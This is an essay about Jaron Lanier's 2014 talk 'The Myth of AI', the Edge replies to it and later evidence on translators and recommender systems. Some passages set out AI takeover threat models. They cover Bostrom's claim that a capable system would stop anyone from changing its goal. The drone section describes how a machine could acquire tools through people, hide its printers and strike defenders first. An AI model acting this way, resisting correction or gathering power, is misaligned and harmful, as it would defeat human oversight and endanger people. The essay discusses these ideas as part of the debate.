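# Jaron Lanier's "The Myth of AI" (2014) and the replies to it

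## The 2014 talk and the debate it joined

The American computer scientist Jaron Lanier gave the talk "The Myth of AI" in November 2014. The website Edge published it on November 14 and invited scientists and writers to comment. Lanier discusses the belief that computers are becoming a new kind of person that will surpass people and take over from them. He calls this belief a mythology. He praises the techniques called artificial intelligence, but blames the mythology around them for harm to engineering, science and the economy.

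He also claims that people who fear a superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds human intelligence in general, are worrying about the wrong thing. This claim is independent of his claim about translators. Someone could agree that the mythology deprives translators of pay they are owed and still expect a superintelligence to be dangerous.

### How the talk came about

Lanier made his name in virtual reality. In the 1980s he co-founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual-reality goggles and gloves, and Edge's *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006) credits him with coining the term "virtual reality". By 2014 he was working at Microsoft's research arm and had written *Who Owns the Future?*, a book about online companies that grow rich on information their users give away. He had also built some of the technology he was talking about, and mentions that he had been chief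 scientist of the company whose purchase took Google into face recognition. He was therefore criticizing his own industry, and he counts himself among the people whom the digital economy has treated well.

In his introduction, John Brockman, the founder and publisher of Edge, says that Lanier dropped in on him one weekend in San Francisco, wanting to talk about news reports in which the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI. Lanier talked for an hour without interruption. As he was leaving, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived, heard what the topic had been, and told them to read his piece the following week. That piece, on weapons that select their own targets, ran on the front page on 12 November. Brockman adds that the subject was not new, and points to Bill Joy's 2000 essay in *Wired* and Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour*.

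The published text still reads like an hour-long talk. Lanier cites no studies, gives hardly any figures, and repeats himself. Most of his claims are observations from inside the industry, and readers have to look elsewhere for evidence of how widely they hold.

### Edge and the Reality Club

Edge was an "online salon", in the words of the announcement for Brockman's talk *Possible Minds* (2019). Its members belonged to what Brockman called the third culture, scientists and other thinkers who presented their ideas directly to the public. In the site's Reality Club section, invited contributors commented on a published piece. Brockman asked them for up to 500 words "on, but not limited to" Lanier's talk.

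Edge lists eighteen respondents:

- the physicists Lee Smolin, Lawrence Krauss and Neal Gershenfeld
- the biologists George Church and Stuart Kauffman
- the psychologists Steven Pinker and Robert Provine, and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan
- the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Stuart Russell
- George Dyson and Pamela McCorduck, who write on the history of computing
- Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, and Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*
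- Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, the software designer Kai Krause, and D.A. Wallach, a musician and investor

Brockman's terms were loose, and several contributors used their 500 words to discuss the danger of superintelligent machines in general, so the comments can't be counted as votes for or against Lanier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, also took the conversation to be about that wider subject. Four days after the talk appeared, it published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). Its three main points respond to Smolin, Pinker and Kelly, and a footnote discusses Lanier. MIRI noted in an update that Russell's comment reached Edge after the piece was published.

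Musk became the nineteenth respondent when he posted a comment under the talk, but somebody deleted it after a few minutes. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he had meant it to stay private. Business Insider India's *Elon Musk* preserved the wording. Musk put "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most", meaning by late 2019 or late 2024. He said that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, could know how fast the field was moving.

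### The warnings of 2014

The alarm Lanier was answering had been building since the spring. On 1 May, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in *The Independent*, prompted by a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine. They discussed autonomous weapons, economic upheaval and machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that almost nobody outside four small non-profit institutes was studying the problem.

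In June, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on them and not for the return, as Weiss (2014) reported in *Elon Musk*. He also talked of a future like the *Terminator* films. The investor Roger McNamee replied on the same channel that worrying about AI was irrelevant in a world of mass surveillance and unwinnable wars. Lanier's second claim is somewhat similar to McNamee's argument.

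That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence*, the fullest statement of the worry. He argues that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent, and that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources, improve itself and stop anyone from changing the goal. A superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore destroy humanity in pursuing it, without coming to hate people. Writers on the subject call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

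Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 2 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) reproduces the post. In October he gave an everyday version of Bostrom's argument, in which software built to get rid of spam works out that the best method is to get rid of people. Geier's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014) quotes his worry about a machine that rewrites itself while pursuing a goal "detrimental to humanity". Later that month, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* collects these remarks, along with his view that governments should begin to regulate the field. Hawking's best-known line, that full artificial intelligence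 could end the human race, comes from a BBC interview in December and played no part in what Lanier said.

MIRI thought that Musk's and Hawking's comments drew heavily on *Superintelligence*. That fits what Musk said from August on, but it can't be true of Hawking's article or the CNBC interview, which came before the book. The ideas were already circulating, and Hawking and his co-authors named four institutes, including Bostrom's and MIRI.

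Lanier's own summary of the warnings is less accurate. He says Hawking and Musk believed these machines "must be stopped", but neither was calling for a halt. Hawking and his co-authors asked for research, and Musk asked for regulation while holding shares in AI companies. Lanier was responding to the mood of the news coverage more than to the text of any particular warning. This weakens his second claim more than his first, because the harm he sees in the mythology doesn't depend on what Hawking or Musk said.

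### The other sceptics

The philosopher John Searle also rejected warnings about dangerous AI when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Luciano Floridi in the *New York Review of Books* of 9 October. Searle was famous for the "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of it. He had concluded that computers don't understand what they process either, and he now applied that conclusion to Bostrom's argument. He wrote that machines will not rise up and kill anyone of their own accord, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). This is a weak reply to Bostrom, because his case rests on what a machine does. A system that pursues a goal effectively is dangerous in the way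 Bostrom describes whether or not it understands anything.

Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had a narrower complaint. In an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he objected to the habit of describing computer systems as if they were brains. He said neuroscientists had no idea how neurons store information or compute, and would need decades or even centuries to find the deep principles. Jordan is hard to cite in support of the sceptics, though, because he complained on his laboratory's blog that the magazine had misrepresented him. In the passage that Domagoj (2014) forwarded to a university mailing list, in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, he calls big data "a transformative topic" and denies that it is a delusion.

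At the end of November, the blog Utopia or Dystopia grouped Lanier, Searle and Jordan and argued that none of them thought human-level machines impossible in principle. That is doubtful for Searle, who held that no program could understand anything merely by running. It seems right for Lanier, who, according to the same post, told *Vanity Fair* he expected humanlike machines by around 2100. He objected to what people were saying about the software of 2014 and to who gained from those claims.

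### Fourteen years of the same argument

Lanier had been making a version of this case since *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), also on Edge. There he criticized a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", which held that patterns of information are the best way to understand everything, including people, and that fast-improving computers will soon overwhelm human life, perhaps around 2020. He already described AI as "a belief system instead of a technology".

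The argument behind that phrase starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing concluded that if the judge fails, the machine has reached the human level. Lanier pointed out that the human could also have sunk to the machine's level. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they didn't need because they knew credit-rating software rewarded it, stupid behavior that made crude software look clever.

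In *Digital Maoism* (2006) Lanier extended the argument to Wikipedia and to sites that gather links from other sites. He objected less to Wikipedia itself than to the reverence for it and the notion that a crowd of anonymous contributors adds up to a wise being of its own. He wrote that people lower their standards to make such a being seem smart, just as they do for AI. He also noted that Google News was better funded than most of the reporters who created its content. The 2014 talk's complaint about unpaid translators grew out of that remark.

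By the 2014 talk, Lanier had mostly dropped the charge in his earlier essays that AI products don't work, but he still objected to the story told about them. In 2000 he had called the whole AI enterprise an intellectual mistake that kept producing bad software, and he blamed it for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what a user means to type. In 2014 he called machine translation "fantastic" and deep learning networks "incredibly useful", though he still thought recommendation software was overrated.

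### Techniques and mythology

Lanier opens the talk with an odd comparison between corporations and algorithms. He says the American Supreme Court had recently declared that corporations are people. He must mean *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), which let corporations spend without limit on independent political advertising. He then says that companies like Google and Amazon are essentially algorithms, and that they make devices only to connect those algorithms to the public. He asks whether an algorithm is also a person if a corporation is one and the line between the two is fading.

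He doesn't answer the question, and the comparison is weak as an argument. American courts had treated corporations as persons for some purposes since the nineteenth century, but they meant only that a company can own property, sue, and claim certain rights. Nobody inferred that a company has a mind. The comparison is more useful as a hint about interests, which is how Utopia or Dystopia reads it. On that reading, some of the people who promote the coming personhood of AI also profit from companies made of algorithms, which is a reason to be wary of what they say.

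Lanier's thesis is that enthusiasts, who say computers will take over and that this is good, are telling the same story as frightened people, who say it is terrible and that someone must stop it. He considers AI a useful field when it means a set of techniques, such as programs that recognise faces, and he wants more of it. But he thinks the story of a new creature that will be superior to people does damage. He says it sets up cycles of hype and disappointment, makes people defer to software, and hides the workers whose examples the software depends on. This is why, in his most quoted remark, he says AI would probably threaten people less if it were real than it does "as a fake thing". He adds that the story repeats old religious patterns.

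Lanier combines two claims in this remark. He denies that any such creature exists, and few people would have disputed that in 2014. He also compares the harm that belief in the creature does now with the harm a real one would do, but he never estimates the latter. Bostrom could have accepted the denial and every present-day harm on Lanier's list without giving up anything in *Superintelligence*, which is about machines that nobody had yet built.

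It is also hard to say where techniques stop and mythology starts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil raised this problem against the earlier essay in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He argued that once a program achieves some goal of AI, people stop calling it AI and call it a useful technique, so that AI is always fake by definition. Kelly made a similar point in his reply to the 2014 talk. Lanier could answer that he is separating tools from persons, and that a tool remains a tool however capable it becomes. But he offers no test for when a machine would count as a person. In 2000 he had written that whether to extend to computers the empathy and rights that people owe one another is "ultimately a matter of faith", and that he chose not to.

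Lanier concedes in the talk that the term "AI" makes his argument harder to make, because it names both the engineering and the story about it. He considers coining new terms but decides against it. Open to Debate's *Artificial intelligence isn't just technology, it's also a religion* (2016) records that he still had to begin by separating the two meanings in March 2016, at a public debate in New York on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence".

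## The harms Lanier blames on the mythology

Lanier presents the three harms in increasing order of seriousness, from broken promises to unpaid translators. For each, he needs to show that the damage is real and that belief in a coming machine person causes it. Evidence since 2014 supports his claims about the damage fairly well, at least for translators, but supports his claims about the cause much less.

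### Promises and winters

People who expect a complete artificial mind tend to promise complete products. Lanier's examples are a fully self-driving car, when engineers can only build one that drives itself some of the time, and a program that holds a full conversation, when they can only build one that understands enough to operate a device. When the promised product doesn't arrive, funders lose patience, startups fail and people lose their careers. Researchers call such a period an AI winter. Lanier adds that who gets hurt is largely luck, because it depends on when someone entered the field. He doesn't claim that this complaint is original.

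Machine translation had one of the first AI winters. Frey, an economist at Oxford, describes it in an essay on translators and AI. The field attracted attention and optimism because of a 1954 experiment on an IBM computer and because Americans wanted to read Russian scientific papers during the Cold War. In 1966 the ALPAC committee questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and research funding fell.

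There has been no general AI winter since Lanier's talk. Investment in the field has instead grown sharply, and one of the two overpromises he cited has come true. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and as of late 2026 ordinary people hold long conversations with such programs on almost any subject. Lanier never said this was impossible, only that the promise was premature, which it was in 2014.

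Self-driving cars fit his description better. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it didn't. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in 2024. Driverless cars had a small winter while the rest of AI was booming. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept going and now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though only within areas it has chosen and mapped.

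The mythology probably didn't cause any of this. The translation researchers of the 1950s promised readable Russian science, and people could be disappointed by that without imagining a new kind of person. Carmakers have an ordinary financial reason to promise full autonomy, since a taxi company must still pay a driver who is needed only some of the time. Founders in biotechnology and nuclear fusion also overpromise, though they have no story about artificial life to draw on. The mythology may make investors more credulous about AI than about other things, but Lanier offers no comparison to show that it does.

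### Recommendations without a baseline

The next harm is that people defer too readily to recommendation engines, the software that suggests films, goods, news or partners based on people's past choices. Lanier points out that people learn in childhood to get along with others, so they tend to go along with a program's guesses about what they like as well. Users believe the software knows them, and they can't check, because they never see what they would have chosen without it. His main example was Netflix, whose streaming catalog in 2014 he thought was so thin that the recommendations mostly distracted viewers from how little there was to watch.

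His deeper objection is that a recommendation engine learns from choices it has already influenced, so its records mix what people like with what it got them to choose. Suppose that 100 viewers are evenly split in preferring film A or film B, and that the system promotes A. If 80 of them watch whatever it promotes and the other 20 choose by taste, ten for each film, the record shows 90 viewings of A and ten of B. A system that treats this record as a measure of taste will then promote A even more. Nobody intends this, but the records become unreliable as a measure of taste. Lanier expects "a rise of nonsense" from this more than a rise of evil.

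A company can measure the effect of promotion more cleanly by showing no recommendations to a randomly chosen group of viewers. In the example, that group splits 50 to 50, so the effect of the promotion is the gap between 50 and 90. A company willing to run this experiment would have a baseline, contrary to Lanier's claim that there was none. But he also said that the baseline would have to come from people the system had never influenced, and choosing viewers at random doesn't guarantee that.

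Suppose that years of promotion have led 20 of the 50 people who preferred B to prefer A. A group without recommendations now splits 70 to 30. Of every 100 people who get recommendations, 80 still take A and the remaining 20 split 14 to 6, which makes 94 for A. The experiment measures an effect of 24 points, although the system has moved people 44 points from where they started.

An experiment on the social network X found something similar. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Many of the 4,965 people who finished had to switch feeds.

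Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. About 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to their views.

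Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed. A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off would therefore have concluded that it had no effect. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram tested only switching it off and found no political effect. The two groups had chosen their own feeds beforehand, though, so they may differ in other ways. The algorithm also didn't significantly change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

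Netflix also compares its recommendations with alternatives, which Lanier said nobody could do. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender while the other got every improvement Netflix made. People with the improved version watched 0.37 percent more hours, and their viewing shifted slightly from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. That counts against a runaway loop in which the most popular titles keep gaining viewers. But the control group still got recommendations from the older system, so the experiment measures the effect of two months of improvements and doesn't show what viewers would choose without recommendations.

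In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of Netflix's whole recommendation system with a statistical model of two million American users. They calculate that random suggestions would cut engagement by 16 percent and that suggesting whatever is popular would cut it by 12 percent. These are large losses for Netflix, but they also give Lanier some support, because most viewing would continue even with random suggestions.

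The same model comes close to separating measurement from manipulation. People are more likely to watch a title Netflix recommends to them than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. In the model, about 51 percent of this difference comes from existing taste, 42 percent from aiming recommendations at the people they will sway most, and 7 percent from the push any viewer would get from seeing the title on the screen. But the model infers taste from each person's viewing history, which Netflix's earlier recommendations helped produce, so some of the 51 percent may be the effect of those recommendations. Zielnicki and colleagues also avoid precise claims about how much users benefit, since people can watch more without being glad they did.

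Companies have a good reason to build recommendation systems whatever anyone believes about machine minds. Netflix tunes its recommender to signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings because they help predict whether subscribers will stay. The feedback problem can also arise without a clever algorithm. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik and others in which telling people what was popular pushed them further toward the hits. The mythology could still explain why people trust recommendations too much. Someone could test this by giving two groups the same suggestions and telling only one group that an AI chose them, but Lanier cites no such evidence.

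### Translators and their examples

Lanier says the mythology becomes a serious matter when it affects translators. For about three decades researchers, encouraged by Noam Chomsky's idea that language has a simple core, had tried and failed to write compact rules for turning one language into another. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results from a corpus, in this case a large collection of documents paired with translations made by people. If "prime minister" occurs in a thousand English sentences and "premier ministre" in nearly all the French versions of them, a program can match the two phrases without using any rules of grammar. With millions of such matches, it can produce a readable translation of a new document.

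Lanier stresses that translation software needs more than one batch of examples. Slang and current events change every day, so companies keep collecting new translations from people who don't know about it and get nothing for it. He thinks the mythology hides this. Companies give their software names and personalities, as with Siri and Cortana, and customers come to believe that a clever machine does the work by itself, so nobody thinks of paying the people whose work it relies on.

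Lanier rejects the usual reply to such complaints, which is that nobody should have protected buggy-whip makers from the car. Translation software still needs translators, he argues, whereas cars have no use for whips. He also rejects the idea that free online services are sufficient payment. He calls these services informal benefits, which help people only from day to day. For example, a musician who lives from gig to gig earns nothing on the day a child falls ill. He thinks a civilization needs formal benefits, such as jobs, savings and property, which support people through such days.

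Lanier's answer about buggy whips shows that translators contribute to the product, but not that a market would pay them well for it. Translators as a group can be indispensable while any one translator's work adds almost nothing, because thousands of others have supplied similar sentences. A company that already has millions of examples will pay very little for one more.

### Translators' work and pay since 2014

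Lanier was right that translators were in trouble, though he was early. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Frey estimates that Google Translate prevented about 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Lanier's 2014 claim of a "severe decline" in pay was too strong for translators with regular jobs. Their pay had only begun to slip relative to everyone else's, and their numbers were still growing slowly.

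The steep fall came later, with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed freelancers on a popular online platform from May 2022 to October 2023. They estimate that ChatGPT's release cut translators' job volume by 9 percent and their earnings by almost 30 percent. Experienced translators seemed more likely to leave than less experienced ones. According to the FT's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, by 2026 translators' share of American employment was almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical wages had fallen below the national average for the first time.

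Many agencies now have a machine translate a text and pay a person to correct it. A Czech subtitler told the FT that one agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for correction. A translator in Taiwan said that checking a machine's work properly was two or three times harder than translating from scratch.

A report from China is less gloomy. The reporter 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' jobs?"), describes a talk by the head of a Beijing translation school. The industry's output shrank in 2025, but the official count leaves out technology firms that sell AI translation, and the translation workforce was still growing 0.9 percent a year. Interpreters have also lasted longer than Lanier expected. He said in 2014 that their real-time translation work would be "going away soon" because of Skype. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse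 Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, found interpreters at LanguageLine still employed, but with heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

Falling pay doesn't settle the argument about buggy whips, because translators would also earn less if they were becoming obsolete. Lanier's case depends on whether the software still needs their new work, and it needs that work less than it used to. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) explains that they can usually translate reasonably well between two languages without many translations for that pair. They need some text in each language, and they can also use any translations in their training data.

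In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) makes a case close to Lanier's. Yamada concedes that translations aren't the main material used to train AI models, but argues that professional translations are becoming more valuable. The argument rests on a 2024 finding by Ilia Shumailov and others that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, losing rare expressions first. As machine-written text fills the web, developers have more reason to want text that they know a person wrote.

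That is a good reason to value human writing, but it doesn't show that developers need translators in particular, and Yamada gives no figures for what developers would pay. Translators who correct machine output do provide something other writers don't, since each correction identifies an error in the model's output. But Lanier's description of a service that depends on millions of translators every day is no longer accurate. The software now depends on nearly everyone who writes, so his argument covers far more people, but developers could more easily do without any one of them.

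Ordinary business practice explains most of the failure to pay translators. Translators have long used translation memories, databases that store each sentence with its translation. According to Yamada, clients and agencies usually own these databases under contract, and agencies pay less for a new sentence that resembles a stored one. People in the industry were already arguing about ownership in 2000, long before Siri. The law often helps AI developers too. Japan generally lets them analyze copyrighted works for training without permission, and the European Union does too unless the rights holder opts out.

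Google Translate also fits poorly with Lanier's claim that the mythology harms translators. It has no personality and its name only describes what it does, yet translators did worse where people used it. The mythology may help companies avoid questions about who did the work, but contracts and copyright law would leave translators without payment anyway.

### Data dignity

Lanier's remedy is to track who contributed to a system's output and pay them, an idea he and the economist Glen Weyl promoted as "data dignity". He returned to it in *There Is No A.I.*, a 2023 essay for *The New Yorker*, where he says people should think of AI as a form of human collaboration rather than as a creature. He imagines someone asking for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. The system would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers who mattered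 most to the result, so that they could get credit and perhaps money. He has kept to this view, which Boran (2026) discusses in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, after Lanier's appearance on the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast that June.

Tracing each person's contribution to a model is hard. The most direct way to find out whether a painter's work affected the model is to retrain it without the paintings and compare the results, but doing this for millions of contributors would be too expensive. Cheaper methods only estimate the influence. Removing one person's work usually makes no noticeable difference, even though the model couldn't exist without everyone's combined work.

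The payments could also be tiny. If developers shared $10 billion a year among a billion people, each would get $10. Lanier would start by paying the few people who mattered most to a given output. Those payments might be worth having, but nearly everyone else would get nothing, including the ordinary translators for whom he wanted formal benefits.

Yamada prefers collective payment, modeled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians, and contracts that state whether a client may use a translation for training. A society can divide money by rough rules without tracing every output. Older contracts would still be a problem, because commercial translators usually sign their rights over to the client, who would then have the better claim to the money.

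Some authors have received money from an AI company, but for a different reason. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The settlement covers roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book before legal fees.

The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic therefore paid for how it had obtained the books. The settlement creates no general duty to pay for training data, and under that ruling a developer who buys a copy of each book owes its author nothing more. Under data dignity, developers would have to keep paying whenever someone's work made an important difference to what a model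 produced, however they had obtained the work.

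## The comparison with religion and the killer drone example

Lanier says organized religions often took power away from ordinary people, supposedly to serve a deity but actually to benefit its priests. He sees the same pattern in the digital economy, where translators supply examples to "the AI" and the money goes to whoever runs the biggest computers. He uses this comparison to argue that the mythology of AI does harm now, and a separate example about killer drones to argue that people are wrong to fear a superintelligence.

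### An end of days, a deity and a priesthood

Lanier says that people who were good with computers rejected traditional religion, looked for something more scientific, and then rebuilt the old superstitions. He says they expect an end of days, which they call the singularity, when machines will overtake people and gain all power. In an earlier passage that The Fortnightly Review (2010) quotes, he compares the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take them up to heaven, and says that neither can ever "be verified by the living".

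That is true of the version he describes there, in which everyone dies or moves into a computer. Many predictions about AI are easier to check. For example, Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, quotes Kurzweil as still comfortable with 2029 as the date when machines will match the human brain, and people will be able to check that by 2030.

Lanier says the believers also have a supreme being, an entity that runs the world, that people may be able to influence or pray to, and that they should hold in "terrified awe". He repeats this part of the comparison in a later interview for The Creative Process' *AI · Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything*, where he warns against treating technology as "a new God that we created". The description fits some enthusiasts better than it fits the people who were worried in 2014. The machine in Bostrom's book may have a trivial goal and deserves no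 reverence, and Bostrom wants researchers to work out how to control it.

Lanier illustrates the priesthood with the building of the pyramids, supposedly for a god but really for an elite. His builders work because they believe in the god, but most translators don't know that companies collect their translations, so no belief about AI persuades them to give their work away. The belief would have to influence customers and lawmakers instead, by keeping them from asking who produced the translations.

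Even a perfect likeness to religion wouldn't show that the belief is false. An astronomer who announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth also predicts an end of days and asks the public to trust a small group of experts, but we can find out whether she is right by checking the orbit. At most, the likeness could help explain why people accept the belief on thin evidence, and who gains when they do. Lanier would need evidence for that too, for instance that people who have given up a religion are more likely than others to expect a superintelligence. A simpler explanation for the belief is that people have watched computers improve all their lives.

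An opponent can also use the comparison with religion against Lanier. If religious roots discredit a belief, they also discredit some of the reasons for denying that machines could be persons. One of the objections to thinking machines that Turing answered in 1950 was that God gives souls only to humans. He suspected that many other objectors just wanted humanity to stay superior. Lanier himself had written in 2000 that whether to treat computers as people was a matter of faith.

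### The word "AI"

Lanier's last comparison with religion is about vocabulary. He says traditional religion contains great art and interesting thought as well as harmful doctrine, and that critics have trouble attacking one without seeming to attack the other. He has the same trouble criticizing AI because the term has two meanings.

Kelly wasn't bothered by this. He posted a version of his Edge reply on his blog, The Technium, as *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*. In it he makes the same point as Kurzweil, that people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. He concludes that AI will "remain a myth" even when everyone uses it all day.

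Kelly's explanation doesn't answer Lanier, because it covers why people don't call working products "AI", whereas Lanier complains that people use one word for two different things. Kelly's prediction has also failed. Since ChatGPT came out, companies and customers have routinely called working products AI, including many that would have had plainer names in 2014.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a complaint much closer to Lanier's. She lists programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend goods and match photographs of faces, all sold as "AI". A chatbot that writes fluently gives the impression of a mind, and the shared name lets sellers give the same impression of unrelated products. This account of the harm is more specific than Lanier's. But Bender goes too far in saying that each is a separate system built for one purpose,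 since a single language model can now translate, write software, describe a photograph and work on mathematics.

### Premature mystery reduction

Lanier calls the habit of pretending to understand something before anyone does "premature mystery reduction". His example is neuroscience, where he says nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts. He argues that pretending otherwise raises expectations that scientists then fail to meet and confuses young researchers about what remains to be discovered.

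Some people reply that knowledge is growing exponentially, so full understanding must be close. Lanier calls this absurd, because a traveler who is speeding up can't say when the journey will end without knowing how far away the destination is or what lies in between.

The unknown distance matters less if progress is exponential than if it is steady. Suppose the total distance covered doubles every two years. If the destination is ten times farther away than expected, the traveler needs about 3.3 more doublings, which take less than seven years. But if the traveler covers the same distance every year, the trip takes ten times as long as expected. Kurzweil's account of AI is closer to steady progress. He told Kelly that each new level of ability requires exponentially more complexity, so exponential effort adds levels only at a steady rate. Both calculations assume that nothing stops the traveler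 altogether.

The argument works just as well against people who are sure that the destination is far away. Lanier says "We just have no idea", which should rule out confidence in either direction. Yet he seems to have guessed a date of around 2100 in *Vanity Fair*. Utopia or Dystopia only paraphrases him, so the guess may have been looser than it sounds.

Lanier's example of premature mystery reduction is the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in 2013 for about €1 billion in planned funding over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within a decade. In July 2014, four months before Lanier's talk, more than a hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized the project's narrow aims and management and threatened a boycott. Hundreds more signed later. The project changed its leadership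 in 2015 and put more effort into brain atlases, shared data and computing tools, which researchers still use. It ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain.

Lanier was right to be suspicious of that project, but it turned out to be a poor guide to AI. Engineers built today's language models without first learning how the brain represents thoughts, so they could make capable machines even though understanding the brain was still a long way off.

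His warning about understanding has held up better. Bender discusses what the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues call "makeism", the belief that people who rebuild a mind in a computer will be able to explain it. Language models are a reason to doubt this, since their makers still can't explain much of what happens inside them.

### The drone thought experiment

Lanier then turns to whether AI will destroy people. He asks his audience to imagine that somebody learns to 3-D print a small, cheap drone that can fly and kill a person. In one version, disaffected teenagers or terrorists make so many of these drones that nobody can find them all. In the other, software takes over 3-D printers and sends out the same drones by itself. Lanier thinks it makes no difference whether people or software send the drones. He adds that with enough drones, the cause could even be a random process.

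Lanier concludes that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and that policy should target it. He argues that society needs some way to stop people from doing harm with such devices. He says people in the technology industry don't want to face this political problem and lose themselves in fantasies about AI instead.

Lanier has a point, since stopping all work on AI wouldn't protect anyone from teenagers with drones. He was also right that no software in 2014 could have carried out the second version.

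Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in a footnote to MIRI's response that Lanier's view is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their superior intelligence. Chimpanzees have hands too, and are stronger than people for their size, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do with their forests.

Muehlhauser's comparison points to a flaw in the thought experiment, which is that Lanier makes the harm equal by assumption when he stipulates that the software is doing "exactly the same thing" as the teenagers. The thought experiment shows that a given massacre is equally bad whoever causes it, but it can't show that intelligence makes no difference to how much harm is possible.

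The result changes once the amount of harm can vary. If someone releases 1,000 of the drones over a city and they fly at random, perhaps one in a hundred hits somebody, and ten people die. If software recognizes people and steers the drones toward them, perhaps half succeed, and 500 people die, even though the actuators are identical. A more capable system could also hide the printers, wait until it had a million drones, and start with the people who would organize the defense. Teenagers, by contrast, get bored and quarrel, and the threat of prison deters some of them.

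Muehlhauser's reply also has a weakness, because a mind with no means of acting can't do any harm. Kelly makes a similar complaint in his 2017 essay about "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could do everything at once.

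People used their intelligence to build colliders and missiles. A capable machine with an internet connection could also acquire tools it didn't start with, by ordering parts, paying people to assemble them, or persuading people to help. Almost anything, including a person, can then serve as an actuator, and it is hard to see how a policy like Lanier's could guard every one.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

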